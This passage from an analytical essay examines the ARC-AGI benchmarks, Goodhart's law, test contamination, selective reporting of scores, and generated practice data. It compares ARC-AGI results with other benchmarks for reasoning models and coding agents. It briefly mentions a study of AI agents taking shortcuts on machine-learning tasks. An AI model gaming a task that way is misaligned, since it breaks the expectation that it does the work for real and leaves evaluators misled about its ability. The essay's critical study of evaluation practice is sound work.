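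The end point also depends on how hard the designers look. For ARC-AGI-3, they set up a small game studio, tested 414 candidate games on the public and kept 135. A game could qualify as "easy for humans" if two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, which is a generous standard. With enough effort and a standard like that, the search could continue well after the gap had stopped mattering much.

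Designers don't control how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 passed 85%. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 sixteen months after the test's release, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached 100% within eight months of its release. If each version had exposed a deep and separate limitation, there would be no particular reason for models to overcome each one faster than the last. The pattern fits rapid general progress at least as well, though developers' growing attention to the tests probably explains some of it.

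Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that a test is obsolete when most models score above 90%, but not when only the top two or three score around 95%, just as a school exam is still good if a few students ace it. Their own benchmark of logical proofs includes easy tasks, harder ones and some that no model could solve when they published it. By including the whole range from the start, designers commit to what counts as hard before they see the next models. This doesn't remove the selection problem, but it makes it more difficult to change the definition of hard afterwards.

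ARC-AGI-4 will show whether the Foundation keeps to its original standard. Faisal reports that it is due in early 2027 and will test an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize had written earlier in the autumn that it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems. Most people do not find such work easy. Unless the designers find small, everyday forms of invention to test, they will have abandoned the comparison with ordinary people that gave the first three tests their purpose.

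### Prizes and publicity

The last objection is that the tests helped cause the breakthroughs they are supposed to have foreseen. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) argues that once there is a target score and a million-dollar prize, labs will optimise until they reach that score. It also counts this in the benchmark's favour, as a sign that ARC pushed the field towards reasoning and adaptation.

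Prize money alone had not been enough to produce high scores. The 2020 competition offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams, and two more contests in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each. By early 2024 the best score on the private tasks was still only about a third. Scores rose sharply during the 2024 competition, which offered a much larger prize, but language models had improved in the meantime, so it's hard to say how much of the rise was due to the money.

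The prize didn't always encourage what Chollet had hoped for, either. Mitchell was surprised by how well the 2024 winners did, and a bit disappointed. She had liked the puzzles because a solver was supposed to need little or no practice on them, only a few examples of each rule, and not much computing. The winners generated extra puzzles to train on, created extra examples of each test puzzle, or produced huge numbers of candidate answers. Two years later, Frieder credited a top-ranked system's results to "many complementary design, inference and training choices", several of which were ways of fitting a large model onto limited hardware. Work of this kind can raise a competition's top score a long way without anyone discovering the missing mechanism.

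The clearest case of a test causing research is a harness that a team at Duke University built for ARC-AGI-3, in a sponsored project before the benchmark launched. Nobody would have built that particular harness without the benchmark. The harness lets a model write code to search the record of its own moves, and the team's paper won first place in the 2026 competition's paper track.

The prize is much less likely to have caused reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after ARC Prize announced the $1 million competition, which is too short a time to invent and train a new kind of model. Knoop and Chollet write in ARC Prize's foreword that the benchmark was "relatively obscure" before the o3 result. OpenAI's researchers could have known the puzzles since 2019, and the company did train o3 on some of them, but this doesn't show that the puzzles led it to reasoning models.

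The ARC Prize Foundation's forecast was partly self-fulfilling for contestants, because it told them they would need test-time adaptation and offered them money before they used it. OpenAI's work on o1 must already have been under way, so the forecast about the mechanism was not self-fulfilling in that case. This helps the designers' case, but it also means the Foundation can't take much credit for inspiring o1.

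## How aiming at a benchmark can empty its score, and the reply that the gains are real

Few developers had much reason to tune a model for ARC-AGI-1 while it was obscure. Now the biggest AI companies publish their ARC-AGI scores and want them to be high. People suspected that this kind of pressure ruins a measure long before AI benchmarks existed.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why this happens, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and benchmarks are vulnerable to all of them.

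Regressional Goodhart can occur even if nobody misbehaves. If a score is ability plus luck, picking the highest score selects partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person in town probably isn't the best player. Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits.

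Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a cause of a score in a way that weakens the score's link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who sit two tests, where the results correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores may rise, but a student's result on one test now predicts the other less well. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may be a legend, is that colonial India offered a bounty on dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Benchmark designers want to know how capable a model is, while the company that made the model also wants a high score to announce.

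In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a huge amount. Luck on a test of 120 tasks rarely adds more than about 10 points, so choosing lucky systems mostly wastes effort. But the ARC Prize Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made. The program can't play a new game, yet anyone choosing by public score alone would pick it.

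### Copied tasks, familiar formats and lucky versions

The crudest way to raise a score is to train the model on the test. Developers often check for this by searching the training data for strings from the test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts on machine-learning tasks, notes that such searches miss paraphrased questions. Test material can also enter the training data indirectly, through datasets derived from the benchmark.

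*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more careful check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Even a perfect check of this kind would find only overlap between particular tasks. A training set with 100,000 questions in the same style as the test's would pass if it contained none of the test's own questions.

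Such practice is often deliberate, and most developers consider it legitimate. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, separated it from contamination in an experiment with two older benchmarks. These were HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Each question has four possible answers, and researchers normally check which one the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list. Under this method, models from before and after November 2023 did about equally well for the same amount of training computation. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the models to choose one, the newer models were well ahead.

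If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have been ahead under both procedures. More likely, they had practised multiple choice, which takes some skill; small models, for example, have a strong bias towards option A. The researchers also tried the reverse on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge. When they removed the options, the newer models' lead disappeared.

Information about a test can also reach a model through its developers' choices. Suppose a team tries 20 mixtures of training data, keeps the one with the best benchmark score, and then makes its next design decision the same way. No test question enters the training data, but the finished model will suit this test better than an equally good test the team never used. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Google and Meta chose the training data for their Gemma and Llama 3 models partly through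 extensive trials of this kind.

Some of the gain from such choices is real, because some mixtures are better than others. We can estimate how much with the simplest model in Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the versions' true abilities have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3 points, and luck has one of 4.5 points. If both follow a bell curve, the real share of any version's lead over the average is 3² ÷ (3² + 4.5²), or about 31%. A version that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 3 points better. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat because Bayes' rule allows this sort of correction.

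Readers can't make the correction if a company publishes only its best result, because they need the average and spread of all the versions' scores. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 120 tasks. The average score will be about 50%, but the best of the 20 will typically score between 58% and 59%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found companies doing this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Its organisers let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between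 them. That gap is within the margin of error, but a company could still have published the higher score.

Singh and colleagues also simulated a contest in which a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could submit several versions and its rival only one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result. The test with identical copies is still convincing, because no difference in quality could have produced the gap.

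### How generated puzzles get around a hidden test set

Hidden tasks and a single official run protect the first two ARC-AGI tests fairly well against copied answers and lucky versions. They do much less about practice, because developers can manufacture as much of it as they like. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple loop for doing so:

1. Ask a model to write new puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have the model solve them, writing out its reasoning.
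3. Check the solutions with a reliable automatic procedure.
4. Train the model on the reasoning it produced.
5. Repeat with the improved model.

Grid puzzles suit the third step because an answer is either exactly right or wrong. For instance, if the model writes a new puzzle's hidden rule as a short program, running the program gives the correct grid. The improved model can then attempt puzzles that were too hard in the previous round. The Foundation thinks the loop can produce millions of tasks.

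A hidden test set normally reveals overfitting, because a model that has memorised its training examples does badly on new ones. But it doesn't reveal overfitting in a model trained on nearly every kind of task the designers might have written.

An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose every puzzle applies two different rules in sequence from a stock of 100, which allows 9,900 combinations, and a system that can't combine rules for itself solves only the combinations it met in training. On a hidden set of new puzzles, it scores about 10% after training on 1,000 random puzzles, about 64% after 10,000, and about 99% after 50,000. The hidden grids never appeared in training and the hidden set is a fair sample, yet the system still can't work out one new combination and would score zero on puzzles that used three rules.

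Keeping the hidden puzzles secret makes no difference here, because the system needed only a good supply of puzzles from the same distribution, meaning puzzles that the same process could have produced. The Foundation concludes that designers must make hidden tasks differ in kind from anything they publish.

People wrote the real ARC-AGI puzzles one at a time and tried to make each one different, instead of drawing on a stock of 100 rules, so even millions of generated puzzles would cover the possibilities less completely than in the example. But the Foundation argues that coverage no longer has to be complete, because reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat outside their training. Practice puzzles that are close to the real ones may be enough. If this is right, the loop works best for models that already have some of the ability the test is meant to measure, and it becomes very hard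 to tell how much of a score comes from that ability and how much from the practice.

The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both grid tests. It points to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the number 3 green and 6 magenta in its written reasoning about a puzzle. The puzzles use those colours, but ARC Prize's prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training. This is weak evidence for the loop, though, because a model could pick up the colour scheme from the public puzzles or from code and discussions about them. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how much it helped.

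Competitors in the ARC Prize openly use generated puzzles. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on them and also fine-tuned its 4-billion-parameter model during the test. It still scored only 24%, which suggests that a large supply of practice puzzles was not enough to beat the test, at least with a small model.

### Harnesses built for the test

Developers can also prepare for a benchmark by changing the harness instead of the model. *ARC-AGI-3* defines two kinds of overfitting that cover both approaches. Task-specific overfitting means building a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those same games. Domain-specific overfitting means building a system specifically for ARC-AGI-3 games as a whole, either by training it on generated lookalikes or by giving it a harness with strategies for such games.

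Hidden games prevent task-specific overfitting, but domain-specific overfitting can still raise a score on games the builder has never seen. Someone who has played a few of the public games might write instructions about which buttons to try first, what to record after each move and how to recognise a completed level, so the model no longer has to discover these things. The Foundation objects that the score then partly measures the intelligence of whoever built the harness.

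Before launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With the Duke team's harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation concludes that gains on games the builders had seen don't carry over to unseen ones. But the game with the 97.1% score is not one of the three the Foundation names as targets, so the gains seem to have carried over, though very unevenly.

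Zeng, Wang and colleagues went much further in July 2026, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-5.6 had scored 13% on the public games in ARC Prize's own test, and it scored 95% with their harness. The harness has the model write each game's workings as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and use the program to plan. Part of the improvement came from selection, because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher setting and kept the better score. Their 99% result with two Claude models used the same rule, except that the rerun switched to the newer model.

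These games were public, so the scores don't show how the harness would do on hidden ones. But writing a program that predicts an unfamiliar system, and then checking it, is a good way to investigate many things besides ARC-AGI-3. It would be odd to call this method overfitting just because somebody first tried it on a benchmark.

### Absolute meaning, rankings and trends

People use scores to decide how capable a system is, which of two systems is better, and how fast AI is improving. Targeting can spoil one of these uses and leave another intact. To see how, we can treat a score as the sum of two parts:

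score = general ability + preparation for this test

Preparation here includes practice on the format, a special harness and lucky selection. Suppose system A has 60 points of general ability and system B has 50.

| Preparation | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | A |
| 15 points each | 75 | 65 | A |
| A 5, B 15 | 65 | 65 | Tie |
| A 5, B 25 | 65 | 75 | B |

With equal preparation, both scores are too high, but A is still ahead by the right amount. The ranking flips once extra preparation raises B's score by more than A's 10-point lead in ability. A smaller lead takes less extra preparation to reverse, and the leading models often differ by only a few points.

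The trend depends on how preparation changes over time. If B's successor has 53 points of ability and 35 of preparation, it scores 88, which is 13 points higher than B, although its ability is only 3 points higher. Conversely, a successor with 65 points of ability and only 5 of preparation would score 70, which is lower than B, even though its ability is 15 points higher.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found all three kinds of loss. Their experiment with listed options shows the loss of absolute meaning, because a high MMLU score partly reflects skill at answering multiple-choice questions. To study rankings, they roughly equalised preparation by fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before testing it. Before this fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly superior on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, while the Pythia models did no better than chance.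 Afterwards, the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models all did about as well as their training computation would predict. The same adjustment removed most of the apparent improvement since late 2023 in performance for a given amount of computation.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, think unequal preparation is a likely reason that benchmarks of similar skills often rank the same models differently. In the sum above, a model's ability term would be about the same on two such benchmarks, but its preparation term would differ.

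Preparation can also change the shape of a trend, which matters for the argument from ARC-AGI-1's long plateau. On MMLU, older models scored at chance level until they reached about 6.9 billion parameters, then improved quickly. After the researchers trained them on 64,000 practice examples, the improvement began at around 410 million parameters. A plateau followed by a jump can therefore mean that the models lacked practice with the test's format. Lack of practice probably doesn't fully explain ARC-AGI-1's plateau, since Greenblatt's search raised GPT-4o's score without further training. But o3's training on public puzzles may have made its jump larger.

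The sum is a simplification, because preparation can't add 25 points to a score of 90%, and it usually helps unprepared systems most. A more serious problem is that the sum treats ability and preparation as separate, which people who defend the gains have good reason to dispute.

### Practice as a way of acquiring ability

A student who works through thousands of varied algebra problems to prepare for an exam also learns algebra. The same may be true of a model that practises on enough different puzzles. In the example with 100 rules, a system could store all 9,900 combinations separately, or learn the 100 rules and a method for combining them. Both systems would get the same score on the hidden two-rule puzzles, but the second would need much less storage and could also solve puzzles with three rules. As practice becomes more varied, storing every case gets harder and a general method becomes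 more useful, so training may well produce one.

Despite the distortion they found, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that training on the test task "is not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The researchers use this example to support giving every model the same preparation, but it also suggests that preparing for one unusual event can make a runner fitter in general.

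The designers of ARC-AGI accept much of this. In a statement that Willison (2024) quoted on the day of the o3 result, Chollet noted that OpenAI had trained the system on the public puzzles, but he also credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". A year later Chollet and colleagues argued that ARC-AGI scores had become vulnerable to a new sort of overfitting because reasoning models had made "genuine progress". On their view, a high score can reflect both overfitting and a real advance.

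A target can also lead people to useful ideas. *ARC-AGI-3* gives chain-of-thought reasoning as its main example. Researchers at Google first tried it as a way of prompting existing models, including GPT-3. It then became an internal project at OpenAI, and finally a model, o1. The Foundation expects the best ideas from ARC-AGI-3 harnesses to follow the same path. This is plausible for a general technique such as Zeng and colleagues' program-writing, but not for a list of tips about ARC-AGI-3's buttons. When OpenAI defended the two settings that tripled its score, its strongest argument was that they help a model keep track of any long task. ARC Prize now publishes scores both with and without such features. GPT-6 Astra's best results were 99.9% with them and 62.7% without. Both scores are accurate, but they measure slightly different things.

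The two sides disagree partly about what the tests are supposed to measure. If ARC-AGI-2 measures skill at grid puzzles, a model can learn from a million generated puzzles and its score is still valid. But Chollet's formula for learning efficiency divides by experience, so practice that raises a model's skill can lower its efficiency. Both sides can agree that models became much better at the puzzles. We would need evidence other than the puzzle scores to tell whether they also became better at learning unfamiliar things.

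### Tasks nobody prepared for

Researchers could test whether the gains are real by giving models tasks of the same general kind that no developer practised for. More high scores on the same hidden set won't settle the dispute, because we would expect them under either view. Most of the gain should carry over to the new tasks if practice has produced a general ability, but most should vanish if it has produced only coverage of the kinds of question on the test. Singh and colleagues saw something close to the second outcome when they fine-tuned models on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The models improved a lot on a test built from Arena questions, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

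When gains on one benchmark don't carry over to another, the failure can be hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 did far better on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 than on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Its skill with puzzles may have been narrow, but the games also require exploration and memory of many earlier moves, which the puzzles never tested, and the harness held the model back. A fairer test would require the same ability as the original and change only the features that developers could have prepared for. The multiple-choice experiment comes close, since it kept the same questions and changed only the way of answering.

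A designer of grid puzzles could write new ones that combine familiar ideas in ways no public puzzle does, then give the public and new puzzles to both people and models. If people did equally well on both sets but a model's score collapsed on the new one, extra difficulty would be a poor explanation for the collapse. If the model also did equally well on both, coverage would be a poor explanation for its original score. The designer would have to run the comparison soon after writing the new puzzles, because developers could feed them into the same loop once they were public.

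## Did ARC-AGI show reasoning models and coding agents before other tests did?

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark of its time to show precisely when leading AI models began to reason. We can check this claim fairly directly because OpenAI and ARC Prize published scores for the same models on several tests in 2024.

AIME is a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives competitors chess-style ratings. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, contains advanced mathematics problems that were far beyond most models in 2024.

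| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1-preview (September 2024) | o1 (September to December 2024) | o3 preview (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | 5% | 18% | 35% | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673, later 1,891 | 2,727 |
| FrontierMath | – | – | 2% (models before o3) | 25.2% |

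Apart from the ARC-AGI-1 scores, most of the figures for the first three models come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Willison transcribed the o3 slides in *Live blog* (2024) as OpenAI presented them, and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* has the FrontierMath results. For AIME and GPQA, the table gives the score for the answer a model reached most often in 64 attempts, because the o1 figures on OpenAI's slides match that method.

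### o1-preview in September 2024

ARC Prize tested o1-preview within a day of its release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 18% of the 100 hidden tasks, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered without extended reasoning, solved 14%. Luck could easily explain the four-task gap. On the 400 public tasks, o1-preview scored 21.2% and Claude 21%, a difference of about one task, and o1-preview took 70 hours compared with Claude's 30 minutes. A chart at the December announcement gave o1-preview a lower score of 13%.

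Other tests showed a large improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview. With a single attempt at each AIME question, GPT-4o got 9% right and o1-preview got 45%. On Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1-preview in the 62nd. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI, says that these contests all took place after the training data ended, so the problems were new to the models.

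o1 did much better on AIME and programming olympiad problems than on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's explanation was that o1 had learned to reuse patterns of reasoning from its training, which helps when a problem fits a known pattern but not when it requires a new one. It described this as a shift from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and concluded that the field still needed new ideas.

ARC Prize recognised in September that o1 was something new, but it based this largely on an OpenAI chart showing that accuracy on AIME rose as the model spent longer on each question. On ARC Prize's own test, o1-preview and Claude had scored almost the same.

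ARC-AGI-1 looks better when the comparison is with GPT-4o alone, because 18% is more than three times 5%. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) makes a similar comparison between the 15–20% that several reasoning models scored and GPT-4o's 5%, which it calls "the pinnacle of years of pure LLM scaling". But Claude 3.5 had already reached 14%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one of those reasoning models, also scored 14%, although it got 71% on AIME. The ARC-AGI-1 scores alone gave no reason to think that R1-Zero and Claude 3.5 were different kinds of model.

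### The o3 preview in December 2024

Three months later, the o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at its lower setting, more than twice o1's best result. The Foundation's claim is much stronger if we date the arrival of reasoning to o3 rather than o1. The remaining question is whether o3 stood out only on ARC-AGI-1.

Percentage points are hard to compare across tests, because a rise from 5% to 18% may take more improvement than one from 50% to 63%. Odds are a fairer measure. A model that improves from 5% to 18% goes from 5 tasks right for every 95 wrong to 18 right for every 82 wrong, so its odds of success become about four times as high. A difference in Codeforces ratings similarly converts into a change in the odds of beating a particular opponent.

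| Test | Rise in odds, GPT-4o to o1-preview | Rise in odds, o1 to the o3 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 13 times | about 120 times |
| FrontierMath | – | about 17 times |
| AIME 2024 | 8 times | 6 times |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 4 times | 6 to 13 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 3 times | 2 times |

These figures are rough because OpenAI and ARC Prize gave the models different amounts of computing power. Still, ARC-AGI-1 ranks far from the top in both columns. FrontierMath and Codeforces scores rose at least as sharply when o3 arrived, and OpenAI announced them on the same day as the ARC-AGI-1 score.

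ARC-AGI-1 had some advantages over the other tests. ARC Prize ran the hidden tasks itself, whereas OpenAI ran AIME and GPQA on its own model. The AIME questions had been public since early 2024, and o3 scored 96.7%, missing only one of 30, which left almost no room to show further progress. FrontierMath had plenty of room for higher scores, and its problems were private, but OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of them.

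The Foundation could also reply that a jump on AIME or Codeforces is ambiguous, because ordinary scaling raises those scores too, while it had barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. The AIME results give this reply some support. ARC Prize reports that DeepSeek V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1-Zero, scored about 40% on AIME. V3 didn't reason at length as o1 did, yet it came close to o1-preview's single-attempt score of 45%. A score in the forties on AIME therefore didn't prove that a model was a reasoning model.

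But a fairly high ARC-AGI-1 score didn't prove it either. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published two days before the o3 result, reports 53.6% for a system by Jeremy Berman and 47.5% for one from MIT and Cornell. These systems generated and refined many candidate solutions to each puzzle. Greenblatt had got 43% from GPT-4o in the summer. All three scored well above o1. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 were good evidence that a system did a lot of computation after receiving the puzzle, but outside programmers could get an older model to do that by writing software around it.

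The claim that ARC-AGI-1 was the *only* benchmark to show the change therefore seems wrong. A more modest claim would be that it gave unusually clear evidence about o3, after other tests had shown that o1 was new.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

Both December scores came from the o3 preview, a different model from the o3 that OpenAI later released. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. That is far too few to cover the kinds of rule that might appear in a hidden set, but because of this training, it is unclear how much of the jump depended on familiarity with the format.

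ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not train the version of o3 released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI, although some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. The model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. At medium, ARC Prize counted seven tasks without a usable response as wrong.

The high setting was harder to test. At first, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not count this as a score because the tasks that came back first tended to be the easy ones. By June, ARC Prize had a usable result, which its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reports as 60.8%.

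This is 15 points below the preview's lower setting. We can't attribute the whole drop to the lack of direct training on the puzzles, because OpenAI had also given the released model less computing power, added image input and tuned it for use in products. More importantly, the released o3 still scored about twelve times as high as GPT-4o without that training. So the advance was real, even if the 87.5% came from a model that had been trained on some of the puzzles and used an extraordinary amount of computing power.

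### ARC-AGI-2 and direct tests of coding

The Foundation's second claim is that progress on ARC-AGI-2 signalled the arrival of coding agents. Coding tests are a more obvious place to look for such a signal.

SWE-bench takes real bugs from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and must write a change that makes the project's tests pass. When researchers introduced it in October 2023, the best model they tried fixed about 2%. OpenAI later had people check the tasks and published a cleaner set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. The following SWE-bench Verified scores come from OpenAI's programming paper and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Introduces o3*.

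| Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 33% |
| o1-preview | 41.3% |
| o1 | 48.9% |
| o3 preview | 71.7% |

Models that didn't reason at length were also improving. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* reports scores of 50.8% for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both slightly ahead of o1. So nearly half the rise from GPT-4o to o3 had come without reasoning models, which weakens the case that coding agents grew out of the ability ARC-AGI measures.

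METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses tasks closer to a coding agent's work. It times skilled people on these tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long a task can take them before a model's chance of finishing it falls to 50%. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its estimates were about nine minutes for GPT-4o and an hour and a half for the released o3.

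All this happened before ARC-AGI-2 scores rose much. The test came out in March 2025, a month after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. On 16 April OpenAI (2025) released o3 together with Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Within a week, ARC Prize found that o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low and medium settings. By June the best score for any major commercial model was 8.6%, from Claude Opus 4.

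Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly, reaching 37.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 in November. METR estimated the same model's time horizon at nearly five hours, with a margin of error from under two hours to about twenty, and Anthropic reported about 81% on SWE-bench Verified. So ARC-AGI-2 scores climbed while coding agents were becoming much more useful, but scores on direct tests of coding had already been rising substantially for more than a year.

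ARC Prize did not read its early ARC-AGI-2 results as a sign that coding agents were about to take off. In June 2025 it said all the leading reasoning systems seemed to share the same limitations. It also thought these systems fitted the market less well than plain language models. Among other evidence, it noted that Codex and Claude Code looked very different although they were meant to do the same job. *ARC-AGI-3* now cites the same two products as proof that reasoning models found a market.

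The Foundation made one good forecast earlier, before Claude Code came out. In January 2025 ARC Prize wrote that businesses did not trust AI agents because they were unreliable, that progress on ARC-AGI should make agents more reliable, and that evidence for this was starting to appear. It also expected agents to create a lot of demand for computing power in the near term. But the forecast was about agents in general, and it was based on ARC-AGI-1 and o3, because nobody outside the Foundation could take ARC-AGI-2 yet.

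A high ARC-AGI-2 score was also neither necessary nor sufficient for a good coding agent. The released o3 was one of the best coding models of its day and scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting. NVARC's small model, which won the 2025 competition, scored 24% according to Chollet and colleagues, but its developers had built it to solve grid puzzles, not to repair software. The two scores come from different hidden sets, but that can't account for a gap this large.

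A model can do better on SWE-bench because it has read more code, practised with the same tools or seen a particular project before, and SWE-bench has known problems with faulty tasks and contamination. None of this helps much with a puzzle about coloured shapes. When a new model improves on both tests, it is less likely that the coding gain comes only from more familiarity with code. The grid puzzles were therefore useful as corroboration, which is also the word *ARC-AGI-3* uses.

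OpenAI had connected reasoning with coding, using tests of coding, before ARC-AGI-2 existed, so even this help was not especially distinctive. Its programming paper, published in February 2025, also tested models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects that involve several files and give the model no public tests to check its work against. o1-preview solved about 10 percentage points more of them on the first attempt than GPT-4o, and o1 solved 63.9%. OpenAI presented these results as evidence that reasoning helped with practical software work as well as contest problems.

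### What Chollet expected, and how o3 worked

The designers may deserve more credit for predicting how the puzzles would be solved than for the timing of their scores. In the June 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet predicted a solver built around a program search, which would assemble small operations into candidate programs until one fit the examples. Because there are far too many combinations to try them all, a deep learning model would suggest the next step, and another might judge whether a half-built program was worth continuing. He saw language models on their own as "an off-ramp on the path to AGI".

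Chollet also said that a system that could solve the puzzles from two or three examples would be an entirely new way to program, because people could show the computer the output they wanted instead of writing the code. This was the closest he came in the interview to forecasting coding agents. But people usually direct coding agents with written instructions, and Chollet expected language models to remain a poor substitute for programmers. He said a boss would probably realise on the first day that a new programmer was really a language model.

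Greenblatt's experiment that month, in which GPT-4o wrote programs to solve the puzzles, came very close to the system Chollet had in mind. The original version used about 8,000 programs per puzzle and scored 50% on public puzzles. ARC Prize later verified a score of 43% on hidden puzzles for the cheaper version, which used 2,048 programs per puzzle. Chollet had said in the interview that letting a language model run code was perfectly legitimate.

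Greenblatt instead took it as evidence that language models do learn something from the examples in a prompt. A few thousand random Python programs would almost never include a correct one, so GPT-4o must have inferred a good deal about each puzzle before the search began. Greenblatt expected larger models with suitable tools to solve ARC-AGI as they had solved other benchmarks.

Each doubling of the number of programs searched raised the score by about 3 points. At that rate, going from 43% to the o3 preview's 75.7% would take around 11 more doublings, or some 4 million programs per puzzle. At its lower setting, o3 made six attempts per puzzle. However o3 worked, most of the improvement must have come from better reasoning within each attempt.

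OpenAI's programming paper gives the best public evidence about how o3 differed from a hand-built search. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school programmers, OpenAI had built a special system around o1. It split every problem into parts and worked through each part as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 candidate programs.
2. Run them on 256 made-up inputs, and group the programs whose outputs agree.
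3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit the most promising programs, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem.

This system scored 213 points out of 600, whereas 50 randomly chosen submissions would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems without most of the machinery. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had reasoned longest. o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal mark of about 360. The machinery wasn't the only difference, because o3 was also a newer model with more recent training data, but OpenAI found no sign that the contest problems were in that data.

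o3 had also learned to do some of the checking for itself. When it couldn't easily tell whether a fast program was correct, it often wrote a slow, simple one and compared the two sets of outputs. According to OpenAI, nobody had programmed this strategy. It emerged from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

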